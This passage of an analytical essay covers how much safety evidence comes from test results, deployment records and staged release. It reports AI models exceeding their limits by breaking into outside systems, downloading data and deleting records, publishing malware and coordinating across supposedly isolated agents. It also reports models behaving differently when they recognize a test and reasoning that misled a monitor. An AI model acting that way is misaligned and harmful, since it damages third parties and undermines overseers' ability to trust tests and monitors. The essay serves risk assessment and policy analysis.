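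The same document describes Mythos Preview as both Anthropic's best-aligned model so far and its riskiest. Both can be true, because risk depends on how often a model tries something harmful and how often it succeeds. If a new model makes half as many attempts but succeeds ten times as often, it does five times as much harm. The danger from a maker's models could therefore grow even while the maker truthfully reports that they behave better every year.

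Earlier models' records also don't cover new tools or longer tasks. Anthropic's staff let Mythos Preview work more independently than any earlier model. A million ten-minute conversations don't show what a model does in its thirtieth hour on a task it can't solve, just as driving a thousand new cars for a month reveals little about worn-out parts.

### Models that recognize a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. Engineers had to program that deception, but an AI model may behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, because the text it receives often contains clues that it is being tested.

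Opus 4.6's written reasoning discussed whether it was in training or a test about as often as Opus 4.5's did. Anthropic found that this had a moderate effect on the model's behavior, mainly on how willing it was to help with harmful requests. To address this concern, the company compares behavior in tests with behavior in real use. If its models were only pretending to behave well in tests, some of them should behave noticeably worse after release, and Anthropic has seen no major change like that.

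That comparison works well for common behavior. It is much weaker for behavior that occurs once in ten million uses, since both the tests and the monitored part of real use would probably contain no examples. It also can't detect a model that behaves well after release to avoid getting caught.

### The break-ins of 2026

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems in three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January. All four happened in cybersecurity exercises from the same outside partner. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but they did because someone had set up the exercises incorrectly. Anthropic describes the outcomes in a later assessment.

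| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company in four separate runs, downloading user data and deleting records |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into third parties' accounts, then stopped after concluding that they were real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database |

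Someone who only counted past harms would not have expected these break-ins. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It found the first three incidents, which involved six runs, or about one run in 23,500. At that rate, 10,000 earlier runs would have had a 65% chance of containing no break-in. A clean record would be even weaker evidence than this figure suggests, because the runs were far from independent. Four of the six attempted the same exercise and attacked the same target.

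The rate also depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is one in about 69 million, a rate about 3,000 times lower than one in 23,500. But most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to break into anything, so the higher rate is the better guide to what happens when a model on a hacking exercise can reach the internet.

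The break-ins would have been less surprising to someone who had looked at earlier near misses. In February, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without permission, such as sending emails, and that it collected login credentials too aggressively. Anthropic concluded that these faults were unlikely to contribute to serious sabotage because they seemed to come from eagerness to finish the task. It now describes the break-ins as more severe cases of tendencies it had already seen, including recklessness and interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue. NASA's managers had similarly accepted burned O-rings because each flight had returned safely.

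Anthropic's tests before release did not show how serious the problem was. None of them included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite clear evidence that they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So besides the risk that a model behaves well only in tests, there is a risk that it does harm because it treats a real situation as a test.

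### Whether anyone would have noticed

The discovery that nobody noticed the break-ins when they happened does the most damage to the argument from earlier models. Anthropic argued in its August report that its monitoring would reveal widespread misbehavior. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the company had missed these incidents until trouble at OpenAI prompted a search of old transcripts.

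A lack of warning signs is weak evidence of safety if people would probably have missed them, as with drug reactions that doctors rarely report. In the January incident, an early version of a model broke into outside systems during a test before release. METR later drew confidence from weeks of public use of the same model without a major incident. Its statement was accurate, since the break-in happened before release. But the argument from earlier models relies on people noticing early warnings like this one. As Anthropic's reasoning predicted, the less capable model had given a sign of what its successors might do, but the company didn't see it in time. Its first search missed the incident, and it found the break-in seven months after it happened.

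The break-ins don't refute everything in the February report. Its main conclusion was that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goal that it pursued consistently, and it allowed for rarer misbehavior in untested situations. Anthropic found no sign that the models in the incidents had goals beyond the assigned task, hid evidence, or worked together. METR is now investigating independently. As with aircraft, a record may support a claim about one kind of failure but not another.

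The models in these exercises also lacked the safeguards that come with Anthropic's products. The company calculates that the filters on one released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. The products' record therefore depends partly on the filters and doesn't carry over to the same model without them. Another safeguard, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated.

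A company can also be wrong about which safeguards were running. In February 2026, Anthropic listed filters against biological weapons among its protections. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those filters were off for contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anyone who cited that period as experience with the filters on would have been wrong about the operating conditions.

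The incident at OpenAI would have been hard to predict from records of single models, because even a very long record of agents working alone contains no cases of agents cooperating. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Those 700 agents did not fail independently, so their failures should be counted as closer to one than to 700.

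Anthropic's ratings show how much the missing information mattered. In February and April, it called the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models "very low". In June, the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 (the safety document that accompanies a new model) called the risk "low", which Anthropic (2026) then corrected to "very low". The disclosures came five weeks after the correction. In August, the company raised its rating to "low" because of the incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), and it kept that rating in September. Mythos 5 had not changed since June, but people knew more about what it had done.

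Old records can make a new model look too dangerous as well as too safe. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. That rate is still high, but applying Mythos 5's rate to its successors would have been too pessimistic. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% implies for real systems.

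### What adversarial tests can prove

Because earlier models' records transfer unreliably to later ones, developers also red-team each new model, which means trying to provoke it into harmful behavior. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much finding no harmful behavior in these tests can show. The calculation compares the hypothesis that a model gives harmful responses at some rate with the hypothesis that it does so half as often.

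Suppose the higher rate is one in 72,000 and testers run 100,000 independent tests, Kaur's example of the most anyone could feasibly run. Testers would then expect about 1.4 harmful responses at the higher rate and 0.7 at the lower one. The chance of seeing none is about 25% at the higher rate and 50% at the lower one, so a clean result is only twice as likely at the lower rate, a likelihood ratio of 2. For rarer harms, the ratio is closer to 1. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that a result could shift our beliefs, given the number of tests.

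| Higher harm rate | Clean tests needed to double the odds of the lower rate | Clean tests needed to raise the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

Kaur examined eight widely used sets of tests, the largest of which had 2,100 questions. These sets can provide good evidence about harms that occur once in 100 responses but almost none about harms that occur once in 100,000. Tests look stronger when a harm rate is compared with zero instead of with half that rate. In the 72,000 example, this would raise the likelihood ratio from 2 to 4. But for a harm that occurs once in a million responses, 100,000 tests with no harmful responses would still give a ratio of only about 1.1. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is the same as for the rule of three, so it is easy to check.

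Kaur also shows that a single failure can be evidence for a lower failure rate, depending on which rates are being compared. Suppose a model gives one harmful response in 520 tests. We would expect about five at a rate of one in 100 and about three at one in 200, so seeing just one favors the lower rate by about 7 to 1. But if we are comparing rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result favors the higher rate by about 1.5 to 1.

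Skilled testers can do much better than a fixed list of questions. Suppose an expert team would draw out a dangerous ability 90% of the time if the model had it, and would wrongly report one 10% of the time if it didn't. If the team finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 9 in favor of safety. A fixed list would need about 4,400 questions to match that when the harm rate is one in 1,000. But if the team raised false alarms 85% of the time, finding nothing would give a ratio of only 1.5. Kaur therefore recommends trying the procedure on a model known to have the ability, but few developers report doing so.

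A clean result is also weaker evidence if the model behaves well because it recognizes the test. The team's chance of finding the ability might then drop from 90% to 20%. Finding nothing would be only about 1.1 times as likely when the model lacks the ability as when it has it, instead of 9 times, and the team might not know that the test had become less informative.

These figures apply only to situations like those tested. Anthropic's tests missed the recklessness behind the break-ins because they didn't include a situation that would have revealed it, and running the same tests ten times as often wouldn't have helped.

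### Borrowing from safety engineering

Kaur thinks AI developers should borrow more from established statistical practice. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and AI safety groups have taken terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from safety engineering and redefined them so loosely that they no longer provide much assurance. Their paper is mainly about military uses of AI.

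Khlaaf and West's central objection is that engineers can't show that a system is safe enough until they know how much risk is acceptable. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis and proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in everyday life. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and society should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and West object that no public body has set such a limit for AI, so the companies set their own. They add that developers rarely specify exactly what a general-purpose model is for, which makes it hard to say what its failures would be.

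Some of this criticism applies to Anthropic's risk reports, which came out later. Anthropic decides for itself what counts as low risk, and its models have so many uses that no list of operating conditions could be complete. But Anthropic states the conditions its argument from earlier models depends on, gives their record less weight when a new model is much more capable, and admits mistakes. That is closer to good engineering practice than AECL's confidence in the Therac-25 was.

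Statistics can show whether the evidence supports a stated limit on risk, but not how much risk people should accept. Until Anthropic attaches a rate to "very low" and "low", nobody can calculate how many clean runs would support its rating or how many break-ins would refute it.

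## What can justify release while the record is short?

Makers learn much of what they know about a system's safety from its use, so hardly anyone could release a new system if they first had to prove that it would be safe for its whole service life. The usual solution is staged deployment, in which makers release a system on a small scale and widen its use as the record grows. At each stage, the maker claims only that the system will probably get through the next stretch of use without an accident. If it does, the longer record supports a claim about a longer stretch.

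### How long can the next stage be?

In their 2022 paper on driverless vehicles, Bishop and colleagues calculated how long each stretch of operation can be. Suppose a mine has bought driverless trucks, and an assessor is 92% confident that their software has no dangerous fault. Such confidence is plausible only for fairly simple systems in controlled places. The mine wants to be 95% confident that the next stretch will pass without an accident. Under conservative Bayesian inference, after one year without an accident, the mine can run the same trucks for five more years.

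Out of 100 mines in this position, 92 would have software with no dangerous fault, which would never cause an accident. The least favorable assumption about the other 8 is that their software causes an accident about every 2.8 years. Between 5 and 6 of those 8 mines would get through the first year by luck, and nearly 5 of them would then have an accident in the next five years. That is just under 5% of the 98 or so mines with clean records. This assumption is the least favorable because a worse fault would probably have shown up in the first year, and a milder one would probably stay hidden for the next five as well.

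The table shows how long the next stretch can be after one year without an accident, for the same 95% target.

| Starting confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Fixed fleet | Steadily growing fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 72% | 6 months | 12 weeks |
| 82% | 1 year | 5 months |
| 92% | 5 years | 17 months |
| 95% | 100 years | 9 years |

A growing fleet reaches the limit sooner because the limit applies to total use, not calendar time. Suppose a factory steadily puts 100 trucks a year into service. In the first year they run for 50 truck-years, since the average truck is in service for only half of it. The assessor can then allow 250 more truck-years. A fixed fleet that runs 50 truck-years a year would take five years to reach that limit, but the growing fleet takes only about a year and a half. A faster but still steady pace of production wouldn't change this,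 because the record would grow faster too.

A sudden expansion uses up the allowance much faster. In another of the paper's examples, five vehicles run for two years without an accident, which would allow the company to run them for ten more years. If the company then adds ten vehicles a month, the same allowance lasts only 10 months. Adding three a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months, which gives the company more time to notice a problem and decide what to do.

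Nobody can be confident that a car for public roads has no dangerous fault, but a weaker belief can support early tests. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a car will have at most one accident per 100 million kilometers, and will accept a 10% chance of an accident during testing. The method then allows three times as much driving as the cars have already done. After one car has driven for a month, the company can run three cars for the next month and then, say, nine for the month after that. The cars will then have driven for 13 car-months, so the company can run the nine cars for another 39 car-months, or about 4.3 months each.

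This method can't justify the first month, because it multiplies the existing record by three and there is no record yet. The assessor can rely only on the initial 80%, so the chance of an accident in that month could be as high as 20%. It therefore makes sense to begin on a closed track, or with a human ready to take over.

In the bottom row of the table, an assessor can allow 100 years only by already being about 95% confident, and the clean year adds almost nothing to that confidence. Starting confidence can be badly wrong. According to Bishop and colleagues, the space shuttle's early software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, even though its developers had spent heavily on checking it.

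### When staging fails

Releasing a system in stages can reduce how many people a fault harms before someone stops it, though it doesn't remove the fault. Suppose a fault kills one person per million miles, each car drives 1,000 miles a month, and the company needs a month after the first death to find the fault and stop the cars. With 10 cars, the first death comes after about eight years on average, and the cars drive only 10,000 more miles before the company stops them. With 10,000 cars, the first death comes after about three days, and the cars drive another 10 million miles and kill about ten more people.

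Staged release loses this advantage if harm appears slowly. Suppose the number of people using a drug doubles every month, and its side effect takes a year to develop. When the first patients fall ill, about 4,000 times as many people will be taking the drug as at the start. Each stage would have to last longer than the harm takes to appear, which for DES would have meant waiting about two decades. If nobody connects the harm with the product, even very long stages don't help.

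Staging is also a poor defense against accidents so bad that even one is intolerable. After a year without an accident, the chance of one in the next year can still be about a quarter of the assessor's original doubt. With 8% doubt, that is about 2%, which a mine's operators might accept. But for the chance of a catastrophe in the next year to stay below one in a million, the assessor's doubt would have to be below about four in a million before the first year began, and an assessor can't get that much confidence from a short record.

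A single accident also makes this calculation unusable, because it disproves the belief that there is no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on. If the goal is one accident per 100 million kilometers, an accident in the first 100,000 strongly suggests the car will miss it. But a car that just meets the goal has a 10% chance of an accident in its first 10 million kilometers and a 50% chance in its first 70 million. Later, the assessor needs a method that allows for a few accidents.

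The calculation also assumes that the system and its use stay the same. A company that updates its cars between stages has to show that the update didn't make them worse. If it also expands to new places, it has to show that the earlier places were typical, which is hard early on because a single test car can't sample every region where the company hopes to operate.

Finally, staging requires that someone can stop the system. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a student at Cornell, released a program that was supposed to count the computers on the internet. It copied itself out of control, and he couldn't shut it off. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) says that it compromised 5% to 10% of all connected machines within a day. A company that publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, has the same problem, because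 it can't delete other people's copies even if it switches off its own servers.

### How sure is sure enough?

The mine's 95% target was a choice, and we can't tell from statistics alone whether it was the right one. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists who accept one have to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

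Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists don't need to accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and let other people decide what to do. On this view, the assessor should say "92%" and leave the choice of target to the mine.

The philosopher Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that Rudner's argument had flaws. She still defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of how they have to report their results. An official who asks whether a bridge is safe may want a yes or no. Similarly, Anthropic had to decide how much doubt each label allows when it chose between "low" and "very low" for the risk from its models.

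Value judgments can also affect the probability itself. In 2000, Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to choices scientists make while collecting evidence, such as whether a borderline slide of rat liver shows a tumor. A scientist who worries more about missing a poison than about banning a harmless chemical has a reason to count the slide as a tumor. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas notes that values could not be completely excluded even from the part of science that philosophers had tried to reserve for reason and evidence. An engineer who reads a driverless car's logs must similarly decide whether a sudden stop counts as a near miss. Reporting only a probability doesn't avoid the value judgment, because the probability depends on what the engineer counted.

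### Wrongful release and wrongful delay

Suppose a government can allow a new driverless taxi nationwide now, or wait a year for test results that will settle whether it is safe. If it is safe, it will save 40 lives a year, so waiting would lead to 40 deaths that releasing it now would have prevented. If it is unsafe, releasing it now will kill 360 more people than human drivers would have in the first year, after which the government will withdraw it.

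If the government is 80% confident that the taxi is safe, releasing it now would save 32 lives on average (80% of 40) but cause 72 deaths (20% of 360), so waiting is better. At 90% confidence, the expected lives saved and lost are equal, at 36 each. In general, the confidence required is the harm from releasing an unsafe system divided by the sum of that harm and the harm from delaying a safe one, which here is 360/400.

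The 90% threshold assumes that the government learns something during the delay. Suppose instead that only real use can reveal whether the taxi is safe. A government that waits a year will then face the same decision with the same 80% confidence, and may wait forever. Over ten years, a safe taxi would save 400 lives, while an unsafe one would still kill only 360 people before it was withdrawn, so the required confidence falls from 90% to 47%.

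| Choice, with 80% confidence and a ten-year horizon | Expected lives saved | Expected lives lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release everywhere now | 320 | 72 | 248 |
| Release at a tenth of the scale for a year, then expand or withdraw | 291 | 7 | 284 |

The small release is the best option here because it would cause few deaths and still show whether the taxis are safe. This assumes that a tenth of the taxis would be enough to show this within a year. If the government couldn't withdraw an unsafe taxi, releasing it everywhere would cause 720 deaths on average over the ten years and prevent only 320.

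The table counts every death equally, which is a value judgment. Many people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. If a death caused by the taxi counts double, the threshold in the original example rises from 90% to about 95%. The maker may have a much lower threshold than the public, because it loses sales during a delay but may bear only part of the harm from a death. That is a good reason not to let the maker choose the threshold alone.

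### Precaution and its critics

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting when the evidence is incomplete. Under the best-known version, from the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992, governments shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage to the environment. This version is fairly modest, since it only rules out one excuse for inaction. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever introduces a new technology and forbid its use until they have shown that it is safe.

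In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected that a society can't learn which things are safe if it forbids every trial that might go wrong. He thought trying things, noticing mistakes and recovering from them often makes people safer than trying to foresee every danger does. New technologies also replace older dangers, so blocking them leaves some people to be harmed by those dangers.

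The taxi example supports Wildavsky when only real use can show whether a technology is safe. A strict rule against unproven technologies would keep the taxi off the roads forever, and about 284 more lives would be lost on average than with a small release. But learning from mistakes, like staged deployment, requires that people can notice the mistakes, survive them and undo them. His argument is therefore weak for a danger that is hidden, catastrophic or irreversible.

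The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle contradicts itself. If a government may not take any action that could cause serious harm, it may neither release a drug that might kill patients nor withhold one that might save them. He thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks. He accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes, especially when nobody can assign reliable probabilities to them.

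Sunstein's objection defeats a precautionary rule that forbids every risk, but not the modest Rio version, which calls only for cost-effective measures. It also doesn't show that critics of a new technology should bear the burden of proof. The maker usually knows more about the system than anyone else and can study it more cheaply, which is a practical reason to require the evidence from the maker.

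### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

Governments face the same choice about AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Acting early may lock in rules that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report describes the dilemma but doesn't recommend a policy.

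Some people want evidence of harm before regulation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill about severe risks from the most advanced AI models. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed it, writing that there was little scientific evidence that such models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and said that regulation must be based on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado argued that lawmakers should leave existing rules alone until they understand AI's "marginal risk", meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

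In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that too high a standard of evidence can prevent people from collecting the evidence. Companies decide what to disclose, and some harms are much harder to measure than others. Lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers they notice, because the documents could be used against them in court. Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have often called for more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco and fossil-fuel companies did.

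Bommasani and colleagues report that by 1954, several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer or early death, including one that found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. The tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, and they supported organizations that called for more studies. One executive said, "Doubt is our product". The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each pack that smoking "may be hazardous". After decades of lawsuits, a 1998 settlement cost the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

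The oil industry had good forecasts of harm rather than counts of victims. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute warned that carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. Exxon's researchers later projected global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%. An engineer told the industry's secret task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later, in 1980, the institute published a booklet that played down the danger.

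These histories are weak evidence that AI is dangerous. Casper and colleagues put statements about tobacco, climate and AI side by side and ask readers to guess which is which, to show how similar they are. But people also ask for more evidence when an alarm is false, so knowing that they ask for it barely helps distinguish real dangers from false alarms. The histories are better evidence that companies may hide what they know when disclosure would cost them money. If so, outsiders who see no evidence of harm shouldn't conclude that there is none.

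AI companies may behave differently. Bommasani and colleagues say they don't mean to suggest that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco and oil companies, and they note that many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), however, argues that AI companies use comparable strategies, such as controlling the data and computing power that researchers need, funding academic research and sponsoring academic events.

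The California report, which Newsom requested in the same month he vetoed SB 1047, takes a broader view of evidence than the bill's opponents did. It counts simulations, predictions and comparisons with past technologies as well as observed harm. For example, it says we don't need to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it could do great damage. That is an easy case, because physicists can calculate the explosion. Bommasani and colleagues report that some experts expect the most severe AI risks within months, while others think they are decades away. But the oil industry's forecasts show why it is too narrow to count only observed harm, because much of the damage was hard to reverse by the time it was easy to observe.

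Casper and colleagues offer a partial solution to the dilemma by separating "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do, from "process" rules, which govern how they do it. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban on some use of AI. But it is a reason to adopt process rules, such as requirements to register advanced models, report incidents, protect whistleblowers or let outsiders assess the risks, because those rules would produce evidence.

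This makes the dispute much narrower than the slogans suggest. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by seventeen researchers that Casper and colleagues criticize, requires strong evidence only for "highly committal" policies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarizes points of agreement among AI researchers, also calls for policymakers to set up reporting from leading developers to generate evidence. The remaining dispute is mostly over whether governments should ever restrict AI before a harm has occurred.

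Process rules also create paperwork for developers, and critics worry that the information will lead to stricter rules or more lawsuits. Casper and colleagues answer that major developers have already publicly committed to even the most burdensome measures, such as risk assessments, and that lawmakers will adopt stricter rules only if the evidence persuades them. This is mostly convincing, but lawmakers could misread the evidence. A rise in reported incidents could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that people have become better at reporting. A reporting rule should therefore also require developers to disclose how much people use each system, so that others can calculate the rate of incidents.

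Process rules also don't limit harm while the evidence comes in. If a danger could be catastrophic or irreversible, a government may have to restrict a system before it has good evidence. The taxi calculation shows what such a decision depends on, but no one has reliable numbers for the most severe risks from AI.

### Adding up tests, analysis and a short record

Tests, an analysis of the design and a short record may each be too weak to justify release alone but strong enough together. If their errors are independent, an assessor can combine the evidence by multiplying the likelihood ratios.

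Imagine 100 safe systems, which pass every check, and 100 unsafe ones. The design analysis misses the problem in 25 of the unsafe systems, and the tests miss it in 20. During a short trial in real use, 50 of the unsafe systems have no accident. The number of unsafe systems that pass all three checks depends heavily on how much these three groups overlap.

| | If the errors are independent | If 20 systems fail only in fog and every check misses them |
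|---|---|---|
| Unsafe systems that pass the design analysis | 25 | 25 |
| Unsafe systems that pass the tests | 20 | 20 |
| Unsafe systems with a clean short record | 50 | 50 |
| Unsafe systems that pass all three | 2.5 | 20 |
| Chance that a system that passes all three is safe | 98% | 83% |

Each check performs equally well in both columns. But in the fog column, the three together are no better than the tests alone, because every unsafe system that passes the tests also passes the other two checks. An assessor who multiplied the three likelihood ratios would get 40 to 1 in favor of safety, when the correct figure is 5 to 1.

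Shared errors are common because the same people often design the system, decide what could go wrong and write the tests. If they forget about fog, they will probably leave it out of all three, and a short trial may take place in clear weather. Ariane 5's engineers made this kind of mistake when they left the new flight path out of both the guidance unit's specification and its tests. A safety monitor can also share errors with the car it protects, for instance if both rely on a sensor that can't see through fog. AI has a similar problem because some models can recognize when they are being tested, and Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common. If such a model behaves well whenever it suspects it is being watched, it could pass its tests and also leave a clean record in monitored use.

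Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose a way to keep adding evidence after release. Their example is software that detects traffic cones around road construction. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, or about 4%. Herd and Heinemann start with less confidence than these numbers alone would justify, because the test images may not be typical. A monitor then checks how many nearby cones the software misses in use. Confidence rises slowly while the misses stay within a limit and drops at once when they exceed it.

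The immediate drop is sensible for a safety system, but the slow rise depends on each batch of observations being independent of the others. Batches from the same construction site have the same cones, weather and light, so a hundred good batches may provide little more evidence than one. Herd and Heinemann tried the method in a simulator, where the position of every cone is known. On a real road, a car that misses a cone usually can't detect the mistake, so the monitor would need another source of information, such as a map of the site or a different kind of sensor.

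Assessors can look for shared errors by asking what single mistake would make all their evidence look good. In the fog example, another year of driving in clear weather wouldn't expose any of the 20 remaining unsafe systems. A test in fog that caught nine out of ten of them would leave 2, raising the chance that a system that passed every check was safe from 83% to 98%.
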